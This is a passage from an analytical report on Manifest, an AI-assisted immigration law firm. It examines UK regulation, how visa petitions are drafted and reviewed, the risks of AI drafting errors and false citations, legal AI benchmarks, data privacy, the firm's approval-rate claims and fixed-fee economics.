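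Clients of a commercial IAA firm complain to the IAA, even if a solicitor handled the case. The IAA can inspect the firm's files during an audit, but it does not yet have a compensation scheme. It plans to consult on one in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Immigration advice watchdog consults on £15,000 penalties* (2026).

The IAA has also lacked the SRA's range of penalties. Before the 2025 reforms, its only real sanction against a registered adviser was to remove the registration, according to the UK Parliament document. This made it hard to deal with firms whose work was poor but not bad enough to justify closing them. Rose (2026), in *Immigration firm wins appeal against licence removal*, reported on one such case in September. A tribunal found that the firm had fallen below the expected standards "in a number of respects", but ruled that this did not justify withdrawing its licence.

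The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 gives the IAA powers short of this. According to the Immigration Advice Authority's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act* (2025), it will be able to fine advisers up to £15,000 and order firms to refund fees and compensate clients, up to £250,000. It will also be able to suspend a registration immediately if clients or the immigration system are at risk.

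These powers are not yet in use. On 23 November 2026 the IAA opened a consultation on how to set the fines. The consultation runs until 18 January 2027, and the wider reforms are due by October 2027. The £15,000 maximum applies to each serious or repeated failure, so a firm with several failures could be fined much more.

Manifest has $60m of new funding and could afford several fines. Immediate suspension would be a greater threat because it could stop the London office's regulated work for every client. Manifest uses the same software across its cases, so a fault could affect many applications before anyone noticed, and a problem like that might lead the IAA to suspend a firm.

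Parliament is considering further changes in a bill that went to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) list a clause on enforcing the decisions of the Immigration Services Commissioner, who heads the IAA. The bill would also create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, so Level 3 advisers may soon handle appeals before a different body.

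The IAA is small for its workload. Legal Futures' *There aren’t enough immigration advisers, says rebranded regulator* reported that it had 64 employees and £5.4m in government funding. It also has to deal with people who advise illegally without registering, so it may not have much time to examine how a registered firm's software works.

### The regulators and AI

The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) has begun to train advisers on AI. Its July newsletter, *IAA Newsletter* (2026), lists ten new training videos for registered advisers, including one called *AI in the Tribunal*. The title suggests that the video is about appeals rather than preparing work visas. Lawyers have already got into trouble in appeals for citing cases that AI had invented.

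In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield, a firm built around AI, which it uses to help businesses recover small debts. Manifest's AI-native model would therefore not in itself have prevented it from obtaining an ABS licence, although the SRA would still have examined the firm's owners and safeguards.

Advisers in an IAA firm must meet the ordinary rules on competence when they work with AI. Manifest's software could gather an engineer's documents and draft the application, but an adviser authorised at the right level would have to be responsible for the advice. The IAA tests what advisers know, but passing does not show that they can spot mistakes in a large number of AI drafts, so Manifest would need its own checks for this.

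The law is less clear on software that advises a client directly. The 1999 Act, which long predates chatbots that can recommend a visa, defines immigration advice as coming from "a person who knows that he is giving such advice". A firm that offered such a chatbot to its clients might count as that person, since the Act's ban covers organisations as well as individuals. Manifest can avoid the question in London by having a registered adviser review every recommendation before the client receives it.

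## How a visa case passes through the software and the lawyers

An O-1 petition shows how Manifest divides work between software and lawyers, because it combines routine forms with a long legal argument. The O-1A version of the visa covers science, education, business and athletics. A US employer or agent must file the petition and show that the worker has extraordinary ability, usually with at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as awards, published articles or a high salary. An officer at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these petitions, then weighs the evidence as a whole.

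Suppose a Texas software company wants to hire a Brazilian robotics engineer who has published six articles and won a national prize. The table follows the engineer's case. Manifest has not described the details marked "Inferred", which are based on its other statements or on similar products.

| Step | What goes in | What the software does | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
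| HR data | The engineer's record in the employer's HR or recruitment system | Imports the record and can open a case | A paralegal sets up the connection when the employer joins | A case file with basic facts (inferred) |
| Eligibility check | Job offer, career and immigration history | Makes a first assessment | A lawyer discusses the options with the client | A recommended visa and a fixed fee |
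| Questionnaire | The engineer's answers | Helps with the questionnaire and flags gaps (flagging inferred) | The engineer answers | Facts the software can reuse (inferred) |
| Document gathering | Articles, prize letters, pay records | Tracks documents and sorts uploads (sorting inferred) | The engineer uploads; a lawyer and sometimes an "evidence coach" advise | A set of exhibits |
| Form filling | Facts from the earlier steps | Fills in the forms | A lawyer checks the entries | A draft Form I-129, the petition form |
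| Drafting | Exhibits and the lawyer's strategy | Drafts supporting text | A lawyer sets the strategy; staff help to draft | Draft letters and legal argument |
| Review and sign-off | The full draft | Records each edit | A lawyer corrects it and a second person reviews it | An approved petition |
| Filing | The approved petition and government fees | Handles the mechanics of filing | The employer and lawyer sign | A case at USCIS |
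| Request for more evidence | A letter from USCIS | Tracks the deadline and drafts a reply (inferred) | A lawyer plans the response; the engineer finds more evidence | A response to USCIS |

### Collecting the facts

Manifest Law connects its platform to employers' HR and recruitment systems and uses their data to start cases and assess eligibility. It also offers same-day evaluations of job candidates, which appear in the employer's recruitment software. The Texas company could therefore learn on the day of the interview whether the engineer is likely to qualify.

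Manifest has not said whether a lawyer checks each same-day result. A lawyer would probably catch a wrong "yes" when looking at the case, but a wrong "no" could do more harm because the recruiter might drop the engineer before any lawyer got involved.

People who approach the firm on their own start with an online quiz and then speak to a lawyer, which takes one to three days according to Manifest Law's *O-1 Visa Lawyers*. Clients can choose their lawyer. If they do not, practices under the Manifest brand can pick up the case from an internal marketplace, as Legal Futures reported.

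The engineer then receives a personal checklist and spends three to six weeks uploading evidence. HR data helps little here because an employer's records rarely show who has cited an article or why a prize matters. *Is it risky to use ChatGPT for my O-1*, an article by Davidson on the firm's website, describes a client who mentions an old conference talk in passing. The lawyer asks more questions and links the talk to a publication the client had forgotten. A questionnaire might miss this because clients leave out achievements they think are unimportant.

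Form filling is easier to automate. Form I-129 requires details of the employer, the engineer and the job, most of which are already in the file. Sophy King told Rose that the immigration lawyers she knows "don't want to fill in forms".

### Drafting, review and filing

Manifest has given three accounts of who drafts a petition. According to its O-1 page, the client's lawyer drafts all of it, including the recommendation letters, personal statement and covering legal memo. In *Sang Kim*, Manifest Law's profile of one of its co-counsel, the lawyer sets the strategy and reviews the petition, while a team gathers evidence and drafts alongside the lawyer. Manifest OS lists drafting among the tasks that lawyers use AI agents for.

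These accounts are compatible if the lawyer directs the work and takes responsibility for it. But a client can't tell from them how much of the petition a lawyer writes, and the amount may vary from case to case.

Manifest's AI may work like a rival tool from Parley, a company that sells software to immigration lawyers. A lawyer writing an O-1A petition specifies an argument, and Parley's tool finds relevant passages in the applicant's evidence and writes a draft in Microsoft Word. In the engineer's case, a lawyer might argue that the six articles influenced other researchers, and the software would pull supporting passages from the articles and letters. Manifest has not confirmed that its system works this way, but a job summary on Built In mentions engineers building "retrieval" systems for its AI agents, meaning systems that look up relevant documents before the AI writes.

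All four of the firm's O-1 plans include "2-chair legal review", presumably review by two lawyers. The more expensive plans add a former USCIS officer. The firm's quality staff include Sairah Saeed, a former associate general counsel at USCIS, and Evan J. Law, who spent seven years reviewing petitions in the USCIS appeals office. They should know what officers look for, though Manifest has not said which cases they read.

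Drafting and review take four to six weeks, so the engineer would wait roughly seven to twelve weeks from the first consultation to filing. AI can produce a draft much faster, but the client still has to wait for evidence, signatures and review, so any time it saves is probably mostly staff time.

A conventional firm does the work in much the same order. Holland & Hart's *O-1 Process Flow Chart* shows the firm's staff reviewing the documents, preparing recommendation letters and a legal brief, and dealing with any request for evidence. The main difference is that Manifest gives software more of the work within each step.

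The employer can pay for premium processing to get a response from USCIS within 15 business days, according to Manifest Law. That response may be a request for evidence (RFE), a letter in which USCIS asks for more proof before it decides. The officer reviewing the engineer's case might accept the prize but ask for evidence that the articles mattered to the field.

The maximum time to respond to a request for evidence (RFE) is 84 days, according to Manifest Law's *Immigration lawyers specialized in RFE cases*, but the actual deadline is given in the letter. The firm develops a strategy, suggests further evidence and writes the reply. Only the most expensive of the four plans includes all of this work in the original fee, according to Manifest Law's *O-1A Visa Immigration Legal Services*.

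### The portal and the alerts

The engineer and the employer follow the case in an online portal, which shows its status, deadlines and documents, including earlier versions. For each task, they can see who is responsible, what comes next and when it is due. They can also message the lawyer there.

The portal's activity log is more unusual because it shows employees the exact edits a lawyer makes to each document. If the AI draft called the engineer's prize "international" and the lawyer changed it to "national", the engineer could see the correction. This gives the client some evidence that a lawyer worked on the text, but doesn't show how carefully the lawyer read the unchanged passages.

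Manifest's quality team gets an alert when a case is at risk of missing a promised deadline. It also receives a sentiment analysis of call transcripts, in which software estimates whether the client is satisfied or frustrated. A manager could then ring the engineer before a small problem became a complaint.

Both tools measure service better than they measure legal quality. A client may be satisfied with a petition that contains a serious mistake, or anxious about a good one. A lawyer can also meet a deadline by reviewing too quickly.

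Manifest has not published which AI models draft its documents or how often reviewers correct the drafts. Its job advertisement *Fullstack Developer* mentions automated document generation, case evaluation and chat. It lists Anthropic's Claude only among tools for writing software, so it does not show that Claude drafts petitions.

### Where mistakes can enter

Incorrect facts are probably the most common risk. If the HR system has the engineer's old job title, the software could copy it into the form, the employer's letter and the legal argument. The error would be harder to spot because all three documents would agree. To catch it, a reviewer would have to compare them with an original source, such as the signed job offer.

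AI can also invent evidence. Davidson warns that a client might upload six articles and the AI might cite a seventh that does not exist. Davidson is talking about people who use ChatGPT without a lawyer, but any firm that drafts with similar models has to guard against the same error. Software can reduce the risk by linking every claim to a page in the exhibits, so that a reviewer can check it quickly. Manifest has not said whether its system does this.

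Rules also change, which leaves older documents out of date. Holland & Hart's chart lists premium processing as 15 calendar days, although USCIS switched to business days in 2024. Software that relied on an old document like this could give the Texas company a decision date that is too early. Davidson lists six changes to US immigration rules and procedures between September and November 2025 alone, including an end to payment by cheque.

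An AI model should give better immigration guidance if it looks up the current rules before answering. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested this on 52 invented applicants, comparing two fairly small models with and without access to a collection of legal documents. Access improved the guidance from both models, especially on which permit an applicant needed. But it helps only if somebody keeps the documents up to date.

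Immigration officers can change how they assess petitions even when the rules stay the same. Davidson argues that a lawyer who receives a request for evidence (RFE) can apply what they learn from it to the next petition that same afternoon. In April 2026, Manifest Law announced that Manifest OS was still building a system to show lawyers live USCIS data on RFEs, denials and approvals.

The risk common to all of these is that a reviewer will approve drafts without reading them closely. One British client praised Manifest for producing "a thousand page document" against a tight deadline. At one minute a page, reading it once would take about 17 hours. Most pages in such a file are usually exhibits, so a reviewer can concentrate on the forms, letters and argument, but checking the argument against the exhibits still takes time.

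Manifest Law ties lawyers' pay to client outcomes, which should encourage careful review, and to meeting promised response times, which may discourage it. The firm says it keeps caseloads manageable. Menlo Ventures, which led the April funding round, wrote that lawyers on the platform make more money by taking on more cases. That also gives them a reason to review each case faster.

### False citations in British courts and tribunals

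British judges have repeatedly dealt with lawyers who failed to check their sources. The leading decision is *Ayinde* (June 2025), in which the Divisional Court in London considered two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against Haringey council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately made up the citations.

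In the other case, a claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

The same problem soon reached the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals. In *MS (Bangladesh)* (2025), a barrister who had used ChatGPT relied on an invented Court of Appeal decision, and the tribunal referred him to the Bar's regulator. Later that year it criticised another barrister, who represented two Honduran sisters seeking asylum. He had cited some cases that did not exist and some real cases that did not support his argument. Misused real cases are harder to catch, because a quick search confirms that they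 exist.

In *Munir*, reported in 2026, the tribunal said that a supervising lawyer must check work that others have drafted. This is the decision that applies most closely to Manifest's model. A London adviser who signed off an AI draft containing a false citation could not blame the software or the colleague who ran it.

An O-1 petition relies less on case law than an appeal does. The closest thing to a false citation in a petition is a claim about the engineer that the evidence doesn't support. A petition may also have no opponent looking for errors, whereas in court the other side has a reason to check every citation.

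USCIS does not appear to have a rule specifically on petitions that AI helped to draft. The ordinary rules still apply, so the employer signs Form I-129 under penalty of perjury, and a lawyer who prepares it signs a separate declaration. The US immigration courts do not decide O-1 petitions, but the agency that runs them told lawyers in August 2025 that it had no general ban on generative AI and left individual judges free to require disclosure.

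USCIS also uses AI. *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, a 2026 alert from the US law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a tool that classifies the evidence in case files. The firm blames such systems for a rise in RFEs and denials, but stricter immigration policy could also explain the rise, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed. Still, if software processes the file first, clearly labelled and consistent exhibits may matter more.

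### How AI performs in independent tests

The newest large test suggests that AI still makes too many mistakes to do legal research without checks. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 leading AI models on 413 questions about US law. Lawyers and other experts wrote the questions and a reference answer for each, and the models had tools to search the web and case law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. Models that took more steps or cost more to run were no more accurate.

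According to *Thomson* (2026), which used the same test, an answer had to include every required point, about nine on average, to pass. A model that got each of nine points right 91% of the time would get all nine right only about 43% of the time. A model with a low score can therefore still do a lot of useful work, but even a good draft that reaches a reviewer will often contain a mistake.

AI looked much better in an earlier test by the same organisation, Vals AI. In October 2025, Vals AI compared four AI tools with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. Accuracy made up half of the score, source quality 40% and presentation 10% (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Alexi, the maker of one of the tools, reported 80% accuracy for its product against 71% for the lawyers. Lawyers still did better on questions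 that needed more nuance (Scott, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, 2025).

The two tests used different questions and marking, so the scores do not show that AI got worse. They also do not show that lawyers would beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the harder test. Lawyers make mistakes too, and a fair comparison would be between reviewed AI work and lawyers' usual work.

Preparing whole documents is closer to Manifest's work. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tested models on more than 1,200 tasks across 24 areas of law. Baruo (2026), in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB*, reported that leading models met every requirement on fewer than 10% of them. The tasks had some 75,000 marking criteria in total, or about 60 each on average, and missing one was enough to fail a task.

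There are fewer tests of AI models on immigration law. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) says general AI models routinely confuse similar form numbers and misstate deadlines. It mainly contributes 17,058 questions and answers for training a small model, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the best models make them.

None of these studies tested Manifest's system. The system handles a narrower range of work, can use the firm's own documents, and has lawyers review drafts before they go to the government. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.8 are in use, and current scores are probably higher. The tests support Manifest's decision to require human review, but they don't measure how well its reviewers do the job.

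### Confidential information

An O-1 case contains information that could be used for identity theft. Manifest Law's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers passport and social security numbers, bank details, immigration history and recordings of calls. The firm transcribes and analyses some calls automatically. It stores information in the United States and other countries, so a London office would need to meet UK rules on sending personal data abroad.

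Manifest Law says its platform complies with SOC 2 Type II and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. SOC 2 Type II is an audit of whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. A good result would reassure an employer about data security, but it wouldn't show whether the AI copied the engineer's job title correctly.

The policy lists the firm's service providers by type, such as infrastructure and data analysis, but does not name them, so a client cannot tell from this list which AI companies receive case documents. Before signing, an employer could ask which companies these are and whether they keep the data or train models on it.

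The firm also allows itself to use and disclose information for any purpose once it no longer reasonably identifies the client. O-1 cases are difficult to anonymize. Removing the engineer's name may not be enough if the file still mentions a national robotics prize and six published articles.

Lawyers' communications with clients are also legally privileged, so the client can usually keep them out of court. In *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal warned that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT would breach confidentiality and waive privilege. It distinguished open tools from closed ones, which do not make the information public. Manifest's own platform may well count as closed, but that depends on its contracts with AI suppliers.

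Clients can create a similar problem themselves. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a client's conversations with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, according to Clio, a legal software company. The judge relied partly on the service's terms, which allowed the provider to keep and disclose data. If the engineer asked a public chatbot about an old visa problem before telling the lawyer, that conversation might not be protected.

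### Testing the lawyers' review

Manifest's main safeguard against errors is to put every AI-generated document through several rounds of attorney review and a final sign-off. This is sensible and stronger than a single check, but two reviewers can miss the same mistake, particularly if each assumes the other has checked the exhibits.

Manifest probably already has some of the data needed to test how well its lawyers review drafts. Its activity log records their edits, so the company could publish how often they correct a fact, a citation or a legal argument. A low correction rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the lawyers were not reading them closely.

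Manifest could tell the two apart by planting mistakes in a sample of drafts, such as a wrong start date or a seventh article, and counting how many the reviewers caught when not warned. It would have to remove any they missed before filing. Outside lawyers could also check a random sample of finished petitions against the original evidence.

The company appears to be working on part of this. In another job advertisement, *Legal AI Architect*, Manifest OS asks for someone who can help design guardrails and criteria for judging AI output. Those criteria would measure the drafts, so Manifest would still need a separate test of the people who approve them. USCIS approval rates cannot replace that test, because the agency may approve a strong candidate's petition despite a mistake that nobody noticed.

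## What the firm's published results show

Manifest publishes figures on its size, speed and approval rate, but not on how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Nearly all the published figures come from the company itself, and the footnotes change what several of them mean.

### Engagements, lawyers and cases

Manifest OS claimed more than 3,000 client engagements in its April 2026 funding announcement but did not define an engagement, which could be a single visa or an employer's whole immigration programme. The figure is a sign of demand, but it is not a count of the cases the firm has finished or won.

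Manifest reports having more than 100 lawyers, including co-counsel, and claims in the same announcement that it accepted fewer than 1% of over 5,000 lawyers who applied. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 1% of 5,000 is only 50. Unless far more than 5,000 people applied, about half of the lawyers must have joined some other way, perhaps because Manifest approached them. The 1% figure would then apply to only some of the firm's lawyers.

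*Experienced Immigration Lawyers. Personally Invested*, the page that introduces Manifest Law's lawyers, credits them with more than 250,000 filed cases, the largest number in the firm's published results. According to the footnote, this includes cases from their earlier firms. If each of the 3,000 engagements were one case, Manifest's own work would make up little more than 1% of the total.

The total can also rise without Manifest filing anything, because each new lawyer adds the cases from their career so far. The firm's profile in an American directory of lawyers, FindLaw's *Manifest Law*, lists 11,500 earlier successful cases. An older version of the firm's homepage, Manifest Law's *Modern Immigration Law Firm*, gives a figure of 100,000 filed cases.

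If 100 lawyers with 11 years' experience each handled 250,000 cases, they would have averaged about 230 a year each. That is plausible for lawyers who supervised routine filings at large firms, but very high for anyone writing long O-1 petitions. More than one lawyer may also have counted the same case.

### Response times

Manifest OS also claims to respond to clients three times faster than traditional firms. The only footnote to this claim is a standard warning that past results do not guarantee future ones. The company does not explain which firms it used for comparison, or whether a response means a lawyer's full answer or a quick acknowledgement.

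Manifest can probably measure its own response times from the messages in its portal, but it would need similar data from other firms to support the comparison. Several clients praise its quick replies in reviews, which makes the general claim believable but doesn't confirm the figure of three.

### Four versions of the approval rate

The most important claim for clients is that Manifest's visa approval rate is 15% higher than the national average. Manifest OS compares the firm's cases decided in "Q3 2025" with the rates USCIS publishes for O-1 and EB-1 petitions.

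EB-1 is a green card category with three parts. EB-1A is for people of extraordinary ability, EB-1B for outstanding professors and researchers, and EB-1C for managers and executives of multinational companies.

The firm's website uses other bases for comparison. Some also include the EB-2 national interest waiver (NIW), a green card for highly qualified people whose work benefits the United States.

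| Where the claim appears | Manifest's rate | National rate | Cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older homepage | 95% or 96% | 85% | O-1, EB-1 and NIW, including cases at other firms |
| April 2026 announcement | "15% higher" | Not given | Manifest Law cases decided in Q3 2025, compared with O-1 and EB-1 |
| Lawyers page | "15%" higher | Not given | Past O-1, EB-1 and NIW cases, including those at earlier firms |
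| O-1 page | 97% in the title, 100% in the text | About 93% | O-1 cases decided in Q3 2025, for the 100% figure |

The O-1 page also gives conflicting figures for how far Manifest Law's approval rate exceeds the USCIS average, 7% in one place and 15% in another. The 7% figure fits a rate of 100% against a national rate of about 93%. The 15% figure would put the firm's O-1 approval rate above 100%, which is impossible, and was probably copied from its general marketing.

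### Testing the 15% claim

"Q3 2025" could mean the third quarter of the US government's fiscal year (April to June) or of the calendar year (July to September). Manifest Law's *O-1 Visa Lawyers For European Nationals* gives the national O-1 rate as 92.7%. Espinoza Jaen (2026), in *USCIS Releases Third Quarter Approval Data for Fiscal Year 2026*, reports a matching rate for July to September, so Manifest apparently means the calendar quarter. Espinoza Jaen writes for Manifest Law, but the data come from USCIS. Visalytics, a website that analyses visa statistics, also gives matching rates for O-1 and EB-1A.

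"15% higher" is also ambiguous, because it could mean 15% or 15 percentage points above the national rate. If the national rate is 70%, the first reading gives 80.5% (70 × 1.15) and the second gives 85% (70 + 15). No firm can win more than 100% of its cases, so the first reading is impossible if the national rate is above about 87% (100 ÷ 1.15), and the second is impossible if it is above 85%.

| Visa type, July to September 2025 | National rate | 15% higher | 15 points higher | Could the claim hold? |
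|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1 | 92.7% | 106.6% | 107.7% | No |
| EB-1A | 53.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% | Yes |
| EB-1B | 98% | 112.7% | 113% | No |
| EB-1C (full fiscal year) | 97.1% | 111.7% | 112.1% | No |
| All EB-1 (estimate) | 74% | 85% | 89% | Yes |
| EB-1 and O-1 together (estimate) | 83% | 96% | 98% | Only with a near-perfect record |
| NIW | 35.7% | 41.1% | 50.7% | Yes |

The estimate for all EB-1 petitions uses the mix of decisions over the whole fiscal year, which Espinoza Jaen's *EB‑1A Approval Rate in 2025 and 2026* gives as 53% EB-1A, 15% EB-1B and 32% EB-1C. The same method gives 81% for April to June, when the actual rate was 79.7%, so the estimate may be off by a percentage point or two. The combined estimate assumes that USCIS decided about as many O-1 petitions as EB-1 petitions.

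The claim could therefore be true of EB-1A, EB-1 as a whole or the NIW, but not of O-1, EB-1B or EB-1C individually. The April announcement seems to describe EB-1 and O-1 together, and Manifest would need to win at least 96% of those cases for the claim to be true. If the announcement covers April to June instead, the combined national rate would be about 87%. Manifest would then have needed to win almost every case for the claim to be true on the first reading, and the claim could not be true on the second.

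A client can learn very little from this, because a firm could truthfully advertise a 15% advantage in EB-1A cases while losing almost four in ten of them.

The figures are also old, although Manifest OS was probably using the latest full set available in April. USCIS released the data for July to September 2025 on 20 March 2026, according to Immi-USA's *USCIS Denial Rates and Processing Times in FY 2025*. The national EB-1A rate has since fallen to 32.2%, for April to June 2026, and Manifest has not published its own rate for that quarter.

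### Other explanations for a gap

If Manifest does beat the average, that may be because it takes stronger cases, not because of its software. Manifest Law's *Immigration Firms With a Money-Back Guarantee* (2026) explains that a refund offer reflects the cases a firm accepts and is not evidence of a higher approval rate.

Manifest's terms give it reasons to be selective. Manifest Law's *No Win, No Fee* bars clients from claiming the guarantee if they have ever been arrested or broken US immigration rules. EB-1 and NIW clients can pay on approval, so the firm risks working unpaid if it accepts a weak case.

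Manifest does take some clients with difficult cases. Espinoza Jaen's *EB-1A Case Study* describes a company founder who won approval with Manifest after a petition prepared by another firm had failed. But one success cannot show how often Manifest accepts such clients.

The national EB-1A average is also a low bar for a law firm, because people can file these petitions for themselves, without an employer or lawyer to screen out hopeless cases. Any competent firm that turns away unqualified applicants should do better than average.

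A firm's mix of visas can raise its overall approval rate above the national one even when the firm is no better at any of them. Suppose half the petitions nationally were for O-1s and half for EB-1As. At the rates for July to September 2025, USCIS would approve 73% of them. A firm with 80% O-1 and 20% EB-1A cases that only matched the national rate for each visa would win 85%. Its overall rate would be 16% higher because it handled more O-1s, the easier visa.

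Experienced lawyers are another possible cause. Manifest's older figure of 95% was already 10 points above the national rate quoted beside it, even though it included cases at other firms, where the lawyers presumably did not use Manifest's software. The former USCIS officers who review some petitions may also help, though not all of them specialised in these visas. Manifest Law's *Meet Our Ex-USCIS Reviewers* lists the former appeals officer Evan Law, but also a reviewer who mainly handled work permits, humanitarian parole and petitions to remove conditions on residence.

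Manifest does not disclose how many decisions its percentages are based on, so chance could also have affected them. If every O-1 petition had a 92.7% chance of approval, an average firm would win ten out of ten about 47% of the time, but 40 out of 40 only about 5% of the time. A 100% record over hundreds of decisions would therefore be impressive, but over ten it would be very little evidence that a firm is better than average.

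Some competitors disclose more than Manifest. WeGreened (2025), a US immigration firm, reported 93 approvals for one week in September 2025: 73 NIW, 15 EB-1A, three EB-1B and two O-1A. Clients can't calculate an approval rate without the number of denials, but they can see the firm's volume and mix of cases. Manifest could go further by publishing approvals, denials and withdrawals for each visa type every quarter.

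### Isolating the software's effect

The best test would be a randomised trial. After a lawyer accepted a case, Manifest would randomly assign it to either its AI tools or conventional drafting. The same lawyers would handle both groups and review the work in the same way. Because the firm would choose its cases before assigning them, its selection of clients could not explain a difference between the groups.

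The trial would need about 460 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the O-1 approval rate from 93% to 97% at the usual 5% significance level. Manifest may have enough clients for this, but the trial could take a year or more.

Approval rates also make it hard to detect differences between the groups when most petitions succeed anyway. Requests for evidence would be a more sensitive measure. Davidson's *USCIS Q3 Data* reports that USCIS sent them in 18.7% of O-1 cases in the first nine months of fiscal 2025. Manifest could compare how often each group received one, along with lawyers' hours and the factual errors found in review. The software would still be a success if the AI group did equally well with half the lawyers' time.

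Manifest could more easily compare each lawyer's record on each type of visa before and after they joined the firm. It already collects some of this history for its marketing. It would have to measure each result against the national approval rate for the same quarter, because USCIS has become much stricter on EB-1A petitions. Even then, better support staff or stronger clients could explain an improvement.

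### Reviews, rankings and discipline

There is little independent evidence on Manifest, but it is mostly favourable. The firm advertises more than 200 five-star reviews without saying alongside how many lower ratings it has. FindLaw has only three reviews of the firm, all five-star, and one concerns an employment dispute. Manifest does not appear to have a page on Trustpilot or with the Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about American companies.

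The client stories are weaker evidence because the firm selects them. Every outcome stated in Manifest Law's *Reviews* is an approval. The firm is also careless with some details elsewhere, giving the time for a filmmaker's O-1A approval as 19 days in the heading and nine in the text below.

The April announcement includes a testimonial from a client called Talon Bartolo at Aisera, but Manifest Law's *Business Immigration Services Powered by Cutting-Edge AI* attributes the same words to "Talon B." at Whop, with the same job title. Bartolo may have changed jobs, but a reader cannot tell which company's experience the testimonial describes.

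Professional rankings recognise a few of Manifest's lawyers more than the firm itself. The 2025 Chambers and Partners guide includes one Manifest lawyer, Jessica Lang, as "Up and Coming", and ranks none of the firm's departments. FindLaw lists two lawyers chosen by Super Lawyers, another rating service, and Martindale has no peer reviews of the firm's lawyers. Young firms don't usually have many rankings, so the lack of them counts only slightly against Manifest.

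There is no known disciplinary action against Manifest in Arizona. This is only mildly reassuring, because Arizona disciplines few ABSs. Chief Justice Ann Timmer has said the court lacks the capacity to monitor people all the time, according to LawSites' *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). A complaint against one of the firm's co-counsel could also go to another state's bar.

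### Why the results do not carry over to Britain

Manifest's US results are a poor guide to how well its London office would do, because the Home Office decides UK applications under different rules. An O-1 or EB-1A petition depends heavily on an officer's judgement of someone's career, while a Skilled Worker application depends more on fixed requirements, such as a licensed sponsor, an eligible job and a minimum salary. An adviser needs to get those details right, but has less need to argue at length about the applicant's achievements.

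The closest British equivalent to the O-1 is the Global Talent visa. Most applicants first need an endorsement from an expert body in their field, so a former USCIS officer's knowledge of American decisions would be of limited help.

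## Fixed fees, venture capital and the purchase of a New York firm

Manifest OS built its April 2026 funding announcement around the difference between hourly firms, which earn more when a case takes longer, and fixed-fee firms, which earn more when they finish sooner. It put the American legal market at roughly $400bn, with 90% of the spending tied to the billable hour.

This example uses illustrative figures, not Manifest's. A visa case takes 20 hours. One firm bills $400 an hour and another charges a fixed $8,000. Each hour of work costs either firm $150.

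| Hours the case takes | Hourly revenue | Hourly margin | Fixed-fee revenue | Fixed-fee margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (before software) | $8,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 (with software) | $3,200 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $6,800 |
| 40 (the case runs into trouble) | $16,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

If software cuts the work to eight hours, the hourly firm loses $3,000 of its margin on the case and the fixed-fee firm earns an extra $1,800.

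If the hourly firm has other clients waiting, it loses no income by using the software. It can do two and a half cases in the 20 hours that one used to take, and still bill $8,000. The fixed-fee firm would collect $20,000 for the same hours, so it has much more to gain from the software.

The fixed-fee firm also takes the risk that a case overruns. If USCIS asks for more evidence and the work grows to 40 hours, the firm's margin falls to $2,000, and it loses money beyond about 53 hours. The firm therefore has a reason to turn down difficult cases or charge more for them.

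### What Manifest charges

Manifest Law publishes starting prices for individuals and startups. Its *US visa strategy for founders* lists those for the O-1A and the E-2, a visa for investors from certain countries. The other two prices come from a promotional page on the firm's website.

| Visa | Manifest's fee starts at |
|---|---|
| H-1B | $3,475 |
| O-1A | $6,999 |
| E-2 | $7,500 |
| EB-1 green card | $8,995 |

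The firm quotes a final fee after a first call, based on how complex the case is, and promises not to change it. Clients on some plans can take up to 12 months to pay.

The fixed price covers only the work in the client's plan. A client on a cheaper O-1A plan may have to pay more if USCIS asks for further evidence, and so still bears part of the risk of extra work.

Large employers also pay per case, but Manifest does not publish the prices it charges them. According to Manifest Law's *The AI-Native Immigration Law Firm For Your Global Workforce*, the fee includes advice, portal access and coordination between countries. An employer would need a quote to tell whether Manifest is cheaper than its current firm.

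Some plans carry a money-back guarantee. According to Manifest Law, clients must ask for the refund in writing within 30 days of a denial and must keep the firm as their lawyer for any request for evidence, so a client who leaves partway through a case gives up the refund. The firm decides case by case whether to offer the guarantee to corporate clients.

### Objections to the fixed fee

The main objection to fixed fees is that they reward a firm for cutting corners. In the example, a firm that skips two hours of review saves $300, and the client may never notice. An hourly firm would have billed $800 for those two hours, so it is tempted to review more than the case needs.

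A refund guarantee partly corrects this. If the firm has to refund its whole $8,000 fee after a refusal, it saves money by skipping the review only if that raises the chance of refusal by less than 3.75 percentage points. Many small mistakes would raise it by less than that, particularly in a strong case. Clients without the guarantee have to rely on the lawyers' professional duties and the firm's concern for its reputation.

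Fixed fees are common in American immigration law, which weakens Manifest's claim to be replacing the billable hour. *Five Immigration Lawyers Who Specialize In Startups*, for example, includes Corstange Law, a four-person New York practice that charges a flat fee per project. A flat-fee firm already gains from finishing a case sooner, so any advantage Manifest has over it must come from better software, a more efficient back office or more capital.

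Clients do not automatically share the savings either. In the example, the fixed-fee firm could cut its price to $6,200 and still make its original $5,000 margin, but it does not have to. It is more likely to cut prices if rivals have similar software and compete for the same clients.

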